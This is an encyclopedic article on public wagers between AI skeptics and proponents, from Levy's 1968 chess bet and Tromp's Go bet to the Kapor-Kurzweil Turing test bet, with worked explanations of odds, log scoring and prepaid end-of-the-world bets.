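# Public bets on AI milestones between skeptics and proponents

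## How a public bet works and what it can show

A public bet on artificial intelligence (AI) is a wager, made under the bettors' own names, on whether a machine will do a stated thing by a stated date. People who disagree about the pace of AI have made such bets since 1968, when they bet on chess. Later bets covered conversation, exams, image generation, mathematics and economic growth. To agree on terms, the bettors have to turn a loose claim like "AI will soon understand pictures" into a test that a stranger could mark as passed or failed, and the loser has to pay.

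Usually a proponent, someone who expects rapid progress, takes the yes side, betting that the machine will meet the deadline, and a skeptic takes the no side. These labels describe a person's view on one question at one time, so the same person can be a proponent about chess and a skeptic about economic growth.

### The case for betting

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is a persistent advocate of public betting who has bet on unemployment, elections, the European Union and AI. In 2012 he published *The Bettor's Oath* on the economics site Econlib. Its main promise is "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." Anyone who takes the oath also promises to state caveats when making a bet, not after losing it, and never to shame a beaten opponent.

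His reason, given in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), is that bets advance knowledge by "clarifying contentions and raising the price of error". The economist Alex Tabarrok had made the second point in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), which defended the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver, whose model made Barack Obama a strong favorite for re-election, had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times* had called the offer inappropriate. Tabarrok argued that a willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief, because someone who doesn't believe his own claims expects to lose money on them, so betting costs him more than it costs an honest person.

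In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson complained that academics are rewarded "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right", and proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions. He also cited an early bet that had a better test than many modern ones. Around 1651, chemical physicians whom the English medical establishment had shut out challenged their rivals to take 200 or 500 poor patients with fevers, divide them by lot, treat half each and compare the number of funerals. The stake was 300 florins.

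Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan conceded that the tax also falls on thinking out loud, though he thought it fell only on people who then refuse to back down when listeners correct them.

### The parts of a bet

A bet needs a claim that two people disagree about and a test that stands in for it. Most problems arise because the test doesn't quite match the claim. In 2008 Caplan bet against someone who thought the European Union was close to falling apart. Their test was whether a large member state would officially withdraw before January 1, 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016, but its withdrawal was delayed until 30 days after the deadline, so Caplan won. One reader of Caplan's blog argued that a loss would have been the real technicality, since the union had not collapsed. Another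 replied that one country leaving was a very bad proxy for collapse, and that both bettors had been overconfident in choosing it.

The yes side can win as soon as a machine passes the test, but the no side has to wait for the deadline unless the opponent concedes early.

Each party's stake is what it pays if it loses, and the ratio between the stakes is the odds. Either someone holds the money or the parties trust each other to pay. In *Long Term Bets* (2019), the programmer Jeff Kaufman described three arrangements he had used: an email between people who trust each other, a joint investment account that goes to the winner, and Long Bets, a registry that the nonprofit Long Now Foundation runs. Gwern Branwen's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explained that Long Bets requires even odds and at least $200 from each side, and that the winnings go to charity. According to Business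 Insider, the foundation also decides who won.

A bet also needs a judge and a rule for disputes. The judge can be an institution, a mutual friend or one of the bettors. In Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, over whether AI will transform the world economy, Caplan has to pay only if he himself finds the change plausible. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan first described their disagreement in a loose paragraph, then dismissed this as "vague poetry" before giving the literal wording. A dispute rule covers what the wording missed, such as who decides an ambiguous case or what replaces an official statistic that the government stops publishing.

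### What the odds reveal about a belief

Suppose a bettor stakes *a* dollars against an opponent's *b* dollars, and thinks the chance of winning is *p*. The expected winnings are *p* × *b* and the expected losses are (1 − *p*) × *a*. The bet is worth taking for the money when the winnings are at least as large as the losses, which rearranges to:

*p* ≥ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability: own stake divided by the sum of both stakes.

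Suppose Ann bets Ben $100 that a household robot will fold a basket of laundry unaided by the end of next year, and Ben bets $100 that none will. Each stakes $100 of a $200 pot, which gives a break-even probability of 50%, so Ann should think success is more likely than not and Ben should think the opposite.

If Ben instead offers 4:1, staking $400 against Ann's $100, Ann's break-even probability drops to 100/500, or 20%, and Ben needs to be at least 80% sure that no robot will manage it. If Ann thinks the robot has a 30% chance, she should take the bet even though she will probably lose, because her expected gain is (0.3 × $400) − (0.7 × $100) = $120 − $70 = $50.

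So an onlooker who sees the bet learns only that Ann puts the chance at 20% or more and Ben puts it at 20% or less. Their estimates could be 21% and 19%, which barely differ, or 95% and 1%. Hanson made the same point with Alfred Wegener, the meteorologist whose theory of continental drift most geologists rejected for decades. Hanson wrote that by offering a token bet at 1:4, Wegener would have been claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents, who called the theory impossible, would have had to bet against this modest claim or let it stand.

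Once a bet is over, people forget that the odds put only a bound on each side's probability. Cowen once lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment and afterwards complained about what such bets prove. A reader commenting on Caplan's *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016) pointed out that Cowen had committed himself only to a probability above 9% and had no reason to be defensive. At odds of 10:1, the party with the smaller stake breaks even with a 1/11 chance of winning, or about 9%. The bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage has the same odds.

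Bettors can reveal more than a bound on their probability by offering to take either side at the same odds, though hardly anyone does. A forecaster willing to take either side at odds of 4:1 on an event has in effect given it a probability of 80%. Silver's model implied odds of between 3:1 and 4:1 on Obama, so Marginal Revolution's Tabarrok suggested tossing a coin to decide which candidate Silver should back at those odds.

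A refusal to bet is harder to interpret than an acceptance. Personal bets default to even odds, and a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that these odds suit people with conventional opinions. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an idea that everyone else puts at 1% holds an unusual view but should still turn down an even bet on it.

### Calibration and the log score

A bet is a crude way to grade a probability because it only produces a winner and a loser. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. A single event isn't enough to check this. If an event given a 10% chance happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the unlikely outcome occurred.

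The log score for each forecast is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and a forecaster's total is the sum of these scores. With logarithms to base 2, the difference between two forecasters is measured in bits. A difference of one bit on a forecast means that the one with the higher score gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did.

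Suppose one forecaster gives a machine an 8% chance of passing some exam by December, another gives it 16%, and the machine passes in time. Their scores are log₂ 0.08 = −3.64 and log₂ 0.16 = −2.64, so the second forecaster is one bit ahead. A tally of wins and losses would treat them as equally wrong, because both thought the event unlikely and would have lost an even bet by taking the no side.

If the machine had failed, the first forecaster would have scored higher, but by only 0.13 bits (log₂ 0.92 against log₂ 0.84). The scoring rule is deliberately asymmetric. A forecaster who gives an event a low probability loses little if it doesn't happen and a lot if it does, and one who says 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity. The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster's true belief is *p* and the stated one is *q*, the expected score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log (1 − *q*), which is highest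 when *q* equals *p*.

In Econlib's *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan granted that a single bet means little, since a person who loses at 1000:1 may only have been foolish to offer such odds. But he argued that a betting record means more, and his own then stood at 14 wins out of 14. Luck is certainly a poor explanation, because a coin-tosser would manage that once in 16,384 tries. But a person who accepts only even bets that he is 95% sure of winning has about a 49% chance of the same record. Several of Caplan's readers made roughly this complaint, that he finds people willing to give even odds against the status quo and takes their money. Finding such people is a skill, but a record of bets against them doesn't show whether his 95% should have been 90% or 99%. One reader suggested that he publish 50 or 100 predictions with probabilities attached and score those.

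### Why bets and beliefs come apart

The break-even formula assumes that bettors care only about the money, which is doubtful when two salaried professionals bet $100. Cowen compared small personal bets to sports loyalties, because people make them to express something and the sums are too small to disturb their finances whatever they believe. He counts a person's investments, spending and use of time as their "real bets". The LessWrong post *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* passed on a technical objection from the economist Noah Smith, that a bet may offset some other risk. An illustrator who fears for her livelihood might bet that AI will soon replace illustrators, at odds worse than she thinks fair, because the winnings would arrive just when she needed them. Her bet would not establish even a lower bound on the probability she assigns to that outcome.

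Tabarrok answered both in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*. He argued that investments reveal only a few coarse beliefs because there are far more possible futures than assets to buy, and that most small, unusual bets are hard to offset for the same reason. He also held that small stakes change what people say. In *Accepting Betting* (2013), Kaufman cited an experiment that partly supports this. The 795 participants gave less biased answers to factual questions about politics when they had something at stake, but the study did not show that their answers were more accurate.

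Publicity can make a bet matter more to the bettor than its small stakes would. The embarrassment of losing may hurt more than losing $100, and the attention the bet brings to a cause may be worth more than $100. If the bettor wants that attention, the bet is partly an advertisement, and an onlooker who uses the odds to infer how likely the bettor thinks they are to win will overestimate it.

Charity stakes make it even harder to judge bettors' confidence. If both parties would have given the money away regardless, the loser's money only goes to a different charity. Long bets also tie the money up. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), Kaufman calculated how this affects a bettor on Long Bets who wants to maximize the money reaching a chosen charity. The winner's charity gets both stakes plus half the investment income, and the foundation keeps the other half. If each side stakes $1,000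 for ten years at 7% a year, the winner's charity receives about $2,967. In an ordinary charitable fund, the bettor's $1,000 would have grown to about $1,967 without the risk of losing the bet. The bettor therefore needs a 1,967/2,967, or 66%, chance of winning to break even on a nominally even bet. The break-even probability is 60% at six years, 75% at 16 and 90% at 32, so someone who declines a 30-year bet at even odds may still be 85% sure of winning it.

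Unlike a change in unemployment, an AI milestone might change what money is worth to the bettors. If AI makes nearly everything cheap, a proponent who wins the bet will have little use for the winnings. If the yes side risks *a* to win *b*, and a dollar is worth only a fraction *v* as much to it when it wins, its break-even probability is *a* / (*a* + *v* × *b*). At even stakes with *v* at one half, that is 67% instead of 50%. If AI kills everyone, *v* is zero and no odds would make the yes side worth taking.

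### Paying in advance

The optimist can get around this by paying first. In January 2017 Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could exterminate humanity. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. If the world does end, Yudkowsky will have had the $100 to use before then.

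The terms are careful for a bet of this size. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He would also win if someone deliberately used an AI under their own control to destroy the world. An agreed third party settles ambiguous cases and, if necessary, picks a substitute for the consumer price index. Heirs inherit the claim.

How much the bet shows about Yudkowsky's beliefs depends on how he discounts future money, because the two payments are 13 years apart. Without discounting, he ends up $100 ahead or $100 behind, so he breaks even if the probability of the world ending is 50%. If he discounts future money at 2% a year after inflation, $200 in 2030 is worth about $155 in 2017, and the break-even probability falls to 35%. At 5.5% a year it falls to zero, and the bet is simply a loan at the going rate. Caplan said he regarded it primarily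 as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Yudkowsky warned against reading much into his bet with Caplan, the best-known wager on AI doom. He wrote that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he had joked that he should use Caplan's winning streak to keep the world intact. The bet is therefore weak evidence of how likely anyone thinks doom is.

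Caplan repeated the bet nine years later with Greg Colbourn, who wants a halt to advanced AI development. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reported paying Colbourn $250 up front in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. The money doubles in under four years, compared with 13 in the earlier bet, which implies an interest rate of about 19% a year. With the same 2% discount rate, Colbourn breaks even if the probability of the world ending by then is about 46%. Caplan thought this bet was a much better deal for him, but he noted that AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected, so someone who fears extinction should be more confident of winning than before.

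Colbourn had already made a larger bet of the same kind. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Vasco Grilo described sending €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. In return, Colbourn would pay him €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if Colbourn or any heir was still alive at the end of 2027. Grilo estimated that stocks would return about 20% after inflation over that period, so he needed only a 60% chance of full repayment to come out ahead.

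Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, called it a bad bet for Colbourn whatever he believed, because a personal loan of €10,000, even at high interest, would cost about €15,000 to repay, and he wouldn't have to repay that either if humanity went extinct. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income, and that his major motivation was to signal that he was serious.

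Prepayment also puts the risk of default on the optimist, who must trust someone with little reason to save for 2028. Colbourn looked into guarantees. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. Escrow, in which a third party holds the repayment from the start, would lock up the money he wanted to use before the end he expected. Grilo went ahead based on what he knew about Colbourn.

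## Bets on chess and Go, 1968–2016

The first well-known bet on AI began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, with no written terms and no judge. David Levy, the 23-year-old Scottish chess champion, had won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy told Levy that within ten years a computer program would be able to beat him.

### Levy against the AI researchers

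Levy thought this was nonsense. A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program shown at a computing conference, and he thought McCarthy was confident because he loved his own field. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled offering to bet £500 when his salary was £895 a year. McCarthy called over their host Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence, and Michie asked for half the bet. An earlier account, *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), gives the same stake and split. Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978.

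Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, joined later. He thought ten years was too long and offered to bet on five. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet from him on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program called COKO, also joined, betting another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his own share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop.

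The stakes were even, so the bet shows only that Levy put his chances above 50%. But he was probably much surer than that, because he had started by risking more than half a year's pay and accepted every increase. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank he held, before the end of the century, and he dismissed the idea of an electronic world champion as science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes this passage alongside a 1979 interview with him.

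Levy explained in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* that no program was good enough for a formal match until 1977, when Chess 4.5, from Northwestern University, began doing well. He beat it that April in the first game of a two-game match, which made the second game unnecessary. In that game he deliberately played an inferior opening move so that the program could no longer rely on its stored openings. He then expected it to make an exchange of knights that he knew it favored, and it did.

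### The match in Toronto

The deciding match began on August 26, 1978, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. Levy wore a tuxedo and sat in a soundproof glass booth. His opponent, Chess 4.7, was an improved version of the same program and ran on a mainframe in Minneapolis.

The program calculated short sequences of moves accurately but could not look far ahead. Levy therefore checked each position for traps a few moves deep and otherwise made quiet moves that would help him only much later. The Spectator (1989) quoted him describing this style as "do nothing — but do it very well." Michie said the style worked against programs but not against human masters.

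Levy overdid his quiet style in the first game and nearly lost, but escaped with a draw. He won the next two. With a comfortable lead, he tried sharp, tactical chess in the fourth game to see what would happen, chose an unsound opening and lost. This was the first time a program had beaten a human master under tournament conditions. He went back to his quiet style for the fifth game and won the match 3½–1½. Some accounts give the score as 4½–1½, but that would require a sixth game. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* has the moves of only five, and Levy remembered that they never played the sixth.

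The match ran into September, slightly past the deadline, but nobody seems to have minded. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reproduces a letter that Levy published in February 1979. It reported that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid promptly, but that Kozdrowicki had not paid and would not give a satisfactory answer to Levy's calls and letters. Levy had therefore collected £1,000 of the £1,250.

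### Levy's other bets

Levy also made a much narrower bet, on the endgame of king, rook and pawn against king and rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of a chess program called CHAOS $100 that within a year they could not get a computer to play it correctly for both sides. They paid him the next year and admitted that they hadn't been able to start.

In 1977 Levy made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the researchers behind the Soviet program Kaissa. Levy staked a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and the Soviet endgame expert Yuri Averbakh was the arbiter. Levy lost the bet about a year later and owed Arlazarov the Scotch.

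Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had heard Levy dismiss the idea in 1974. That night, Thompson worked out that a computer could solve the ending completely by storing the right move for every position in a table. Levy objected that the winning lines were too long, which was a problem for a program that searches ahead move by move but not for a table. Thompson went home annoyed and worked on endgames for about ten years. A public bet against a milestone can provoke people in a similar way and bring the milestone forward. Levy's main bet seems to have provoked people like this, since he thought its publicity made them want to write the program that would beat him.

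After Toronto, Dan McCracken, a well-known writer of programming textbooks, asked Levy whether he would dare to bet again. They agreed on $1,000 for another five years. In 1984 Levy beat Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion. He remembered the score as 4–0, possibly including one forfeit for a hardware fault.

By then Levy could see serious progress and didn't want to bet again. Instead he offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. The prize is weaker evidence of his beliefs than his bets are, because he stood to lose $1,000 and win nothing.

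The prize went to the developers of Deep Thought, a program that had already beaten a grandmaster. It played Levy in London on December 12 and 13, 1989, and won all four games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, Peter Jansen, who operated the program at the board, reported that the bookmakers' odds had strongly favored Levy. Levy himself had predicted a 4–0 loss.

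Levy changed his mind about the long run well before he lost. In the 1979 interview he said he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually be world champion, and that same year he bet McCracken that no program would beat him within five years. Both predictions were correct, though the first put him among the proponents and the second among the skeptics. His 1973 speculation, on which he had bet nothing, was badly wrong.

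Around 1986, Levy plotted the playing strength of the best programs against the year and drew a straight line through the points, which reached the world champion's level in 1997. Yet in 1996, when Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was about to play IBM's Deep Blue, Levy told an interviewer that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to and that he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won 4–2 after losing the first game. Levy still didn't expect the machine to catch up by the 1997 rematch, which Deep Blue won. He explained that for many years he had heard people predict faster progress than actually occurred. That skepticism had served him well in 1968, but his straight-line forecast was more accurate in 1997.

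### Tromp against the Go programs

Go was much harder for computers than chess. As amateur players improve, their grades count down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan, or *shodan*. In 1997 Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a researcher and then a Dutch 1 kyu, one grade lower, thought the answers were too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, he wondered whether people would still give them with $1,000 at stake, and said he would bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match "before the year 2011".

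Cook accepted, which set the deadline at the end of 2010. They arranged to play on the last four days of that December, in the same building as the London Open Go Tournament. Waiting so long gave Cook's side the strongest program the terms allowed but left no time for another attempt.

Before the match, a poll on a Go players' forum, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), drew 36 votes, of which 22 were for Tromp and seven for the computer. Tromp then beat the program Many Faces of Go by four games to none, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. Four wins can't decide a ten-game match, so either the two men had shortened it or Cook conceded early. One forum member thought the games reflected poorly on the computer but weren't impressive as human play either, and reminded the others how weak a 2-dan amateur is.

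The bet was closer than the score suggests. By 2008 all the leading programs had adopted Monte Carlo methods, which judge a move by playing out many partly random games from it, and they were improving quickly. In 2011 the Japanese program Zen reached 5 dan on an online Go server, although in fast games with 15 seconds a move. In 2012 it beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional of the highest rank, with a head start of five stones and then with four. Beating a professional without a head start still looked like a different problem. In October 2015 AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became the first program to do so, beating the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

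### Yudkowsky against AlphaGo

DeepMind kept that result secret until January 2016, then arranged a five-game match for March against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky, who had been warning for years that AI might kill everyone, bet that AlphaGo would lose.

He disclosed this in a comment on Caplan's announcement of their end-of-the-world bet. It was one of the two bets of several thousand dollars that he lost in 2016, and he said he had been "betting with the GJP superforecasters". The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, had singled out these forecasters for their accuracy. Some of his readers later doubted whether he had remembered the superforecasters' view correctly. He didn't give the odds, so readers can't tell from the bet how unlikely he thought an AlphaGo win was.

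His position was reasonable at the time. Fan held the second of nine professional ranks and Lee held the ninth, the highest, so the outcome depended on how much AlphaGo had improved in five months, which outsiders had little way of knowing. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1.

After the second game, Yudkowsky suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that superhuman play might produce games that look evenly matched to human experts but that the machine wins. Lee then won the fourth game by resignation after 180 moves (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016), and Yudkowsky added a note saying that this at least partly invalidated what he had written. Within a week, he had underestimated the program and then probably read too much into its wins.

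The bet shows why it is risky to infer people's forecasts from their fears. Yudkowsky worried about what AI would do once it was much more capable than humans, but he could still expect a particular program to lose a match in March 2016. Five years later, in a disagreement about the mathematics olympiad, he expected faster progress than his opponent did.

### A named opponent as a test

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and a match produces a score, so nobody had to judge whether a program "really" played well. The losers accepted all three results, and the only trouble was over Kozdrowicki's payment. The form of the contest still mattered a great deal.

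Levy's score of 70% in Toronto corresponds to a gap of about 150 points on the chess rating scale. He thought the true gap was at least 200, because he had taken a needless risk in the fourth game. If no games were drawn, a player rated 200 points below an opponent would win about 24% of games but only about 3% of six-game matches. A long match is therefore a much better test of which side is stronger than a single game. McCarthy had originally said only that a program would be able to beat Levy. Chess 4.5 had already done that in very fast games before its 1977 match with him, and Chess 4.7 did it at a normal pace in Toronto. Because the bet was not in writing, less gracious losers could have used these wins to dispute the result.

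A named opponent can also become harder or easier to beat over time. Tromp was 1 kyu when he made his bet, but forum members were discussing him as a 2-dan amateur by the time he played, so the program had to beat a stronger player than the one who had issued the challenge. Levy learned to exploit the weaknesses of chess programs, which made him harder for them to beat than his results against humans implied. He retired from competitive chess in 1978 and was badly out of practice by 1989, which made him easier to beat, though he thought Deep Thought was stronger than he had ever been.

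The payout did not depend on how close the bet had been. No program beat Levy until more than 11 years after his deadline, while Zen had probably passed Tromp's level within about a year of his. Both men were right about the date, but Tromp's win was weak evidence that computer Go was making no progress.

When McCarthy sent Levy his check, he wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and the progress had instead come from brute force, the examination of enormous numbers of positions. After Deep Thought's first win over a grandmaster, McCarthy (1989) noted in a draft paper that the machine had needed millions of times as much computation as its human opponent, and complained that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. Levy had some sympathy with this and told *Omni* that he would rather see a champion program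 that examined a few moves intelligently. But their bet was only about who would win, so a brute-force program that won by 1978 would still have earned McCarthy £250.

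## The 2002 bet on the Turing test

McCarthy had expected that only an intelligent program could win at chess, but brute force was enough. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a contest that looks harder to win by brute force. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which.

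In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting accelerating technology, bet that one would. This was the first bet on Long Bets, where Kevin Kelly later offered to host a second AI bet. Under the terms that Kapor (2002) registered as *Bet 1*, if Kapor wins, $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

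The odds were even, but by Kaufman's method, each man needed about an 86% chance of winning to break even, because the money would be tied up for 27 years. Perhaps both were that confident, but they were also launching a new registry with a famous question, and may have cared more about the publicity than the return.

### The two arguments

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor wrote that he could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. (IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!* nine years later.) But a judge in the Turing test can ask about anything, including art, friendships, personal history and odd analogies between them. People answer from experience, since they have bodies, know how things smell and feel, and have emotions that shape what they are able to think.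 A computer has had no such experiences, so Kapor thought it could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

Kapor also doubted that a machine could learn what it needed from scanned books, as Kurzweil expected. He argued that people learn mainly by experience and that much of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they can't put it into words. A machine therefore couldn't acquire this knowledge by reading. He added that AI researchers had a long record of excessive optimism, most recently in the 1980s, when investors poured money into "expert systems" that could handle only narrow, rigid subjects.

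Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 operations a second per connection. He expected conventional chips to reach this before 2020. He also expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, to run out, but he saw it as only the fifth in a series of computing technologies, each of which had taken over when the one before it stalled.

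The software was the harder part, and Kurzweil proposed copying it from the brain. Scientists had already modeled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would map the rest from inside the brain. He argued that the brain's initial design must be manageable because the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. Most of the brain's complexity comes from learning, and a machine built on the same principles could learn much faster, by reading all of human literature and millions of websites.

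In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling. He answered that future machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn from dealing with people. He thought emotion was the hardest thing to imitate, but the test only requires convincing reactions to it, whether or not the machine feels anything. He also expected a computer would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass, because it has to invent a human life and defend it under questioning, which is harder than describing a real one.

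Large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing, now come closest to passing the test. They owe little to brain scans, so Kurzweil was wrong about how such systems would be built. But he was right that a machine could get very far by reading, which Kapor doubted.

### The rules

Turing had not specified how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil drew up rules in consultation with Kapor to fill these gaps, which Kurzweil (2002) published as *A wager on the Turing test*. A trial works as follows:

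1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they designate, take two of the seats and choose the third member together. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses someone with a middle-ground position.
2. The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, the people who compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
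4. All four candidates try to seem as human as possible, and all of them may make up their histories.
5. Each judge marks every candidate as human or machine. The computer passes this vote if at least two of the three judges mark it as human.
6. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes the ranking if its median rank, the middle one of the three it receives, is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more foils.

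Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both the vote and the ranking before the end of 2029. In the following made-up tally, it passes only the vote:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2, human | 2, human | 1, machine | 2 |
| Foil A | 1, machine | 3, human | 3, human | 3 |
| Foil B | 3, human | 1, machine | 4, human | 3 |
| Foil C | 4, human | 4, human | 2, human | 4 |

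Judges 1 and 2 each mistake a person for the machine, so the computer wins the vote 2–1. But all three foils have a higher median rank, so the computer fails the ranking test and Kapor keeps his lead.

The opposite result requires unusually suspicious judges. For example, two judges might give the computer a 3, the second-highest rank, but mark every candidate except their top one as a machine. The computer could then pass the ranking but fail the vote. If every judge marks only the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, any computer that passes the ranking also passes the vote.

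So the ranking will usually be the harder threshold, and even a perfect imitator would often miss it. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would finish in the top two half the time, or somewhat more often with ties.

A full session consists of at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. A computer with a 40% chance of passing each trial would have a 78% chance of passing at least one of three, a 35% chance of passing at least two and a 6% chance of passing all three. The committee, which includes both bettors, would have to decide how many passes are required and how expert the judges should be.

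### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program was a chatbot called Eugene Goostman that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that it had convinced 10 of 30 judges in chats of five minutes each. The judges questioned a person and a machine at the same time, as the organizers, Warwick and Shah, explained in *Can machines think?*

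The claim relied on Turing's 1950 forecast that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. But Turing never made this figure the condition for passing, as Aaronson noted in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*. The Harvard blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) also rejected this threshold, arguing that a machine passes only if judges are reduced to guessing, and these judges were right almost 70% of the time.

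Kurzweil had the most to gain from a loose standard, but he also rejected the claim that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. He replied to the announcement in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014) and published a transcript of his own conversation with the program. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. Kapor answered "Not at all" when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet.

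The bet's interviews are 24 times as long as Goostman's chats. Even if they were the same length, a program with a one-in-three chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two of the three only about 26% of the time, and it would still have to meet the bet's ranking requirement.

### The studies of 2025 and 2026

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported much stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). They added a longer test to the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

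In the first experiments, 126 students and 158 paid online participants took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Interrogators who were only guessing would choose the machine half the time.

Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B got 56%. Both models were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Their rates were 36% and 38%, respectively, when they were given only some background on the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, so most interrogators could recognize a weak imitation.

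A typical game in these experiments had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online participants and games fixed at 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available, and interrogators chose it as the human 59% of the time. LLaMa's rate was again 56%, and ELIZA's fell to 17%.

The stable figure for LLaMa is a little misleading because only online participants took the longer test. In the five-minute experiments, LLaMa scored 65% with online participants and 45% with students, so its score among comparable people fell from 65% to 56%. A drop of that size could be chance, but the result is no assurance that the models would score as well in a two-hour test.

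Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen ran much longer games in Finnish and reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) that ChatGPT 5.2 passed. They had expected the machine to fail because models are trained on less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, judges identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times. The researchers gave the model a description of the experiment and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it themselves.

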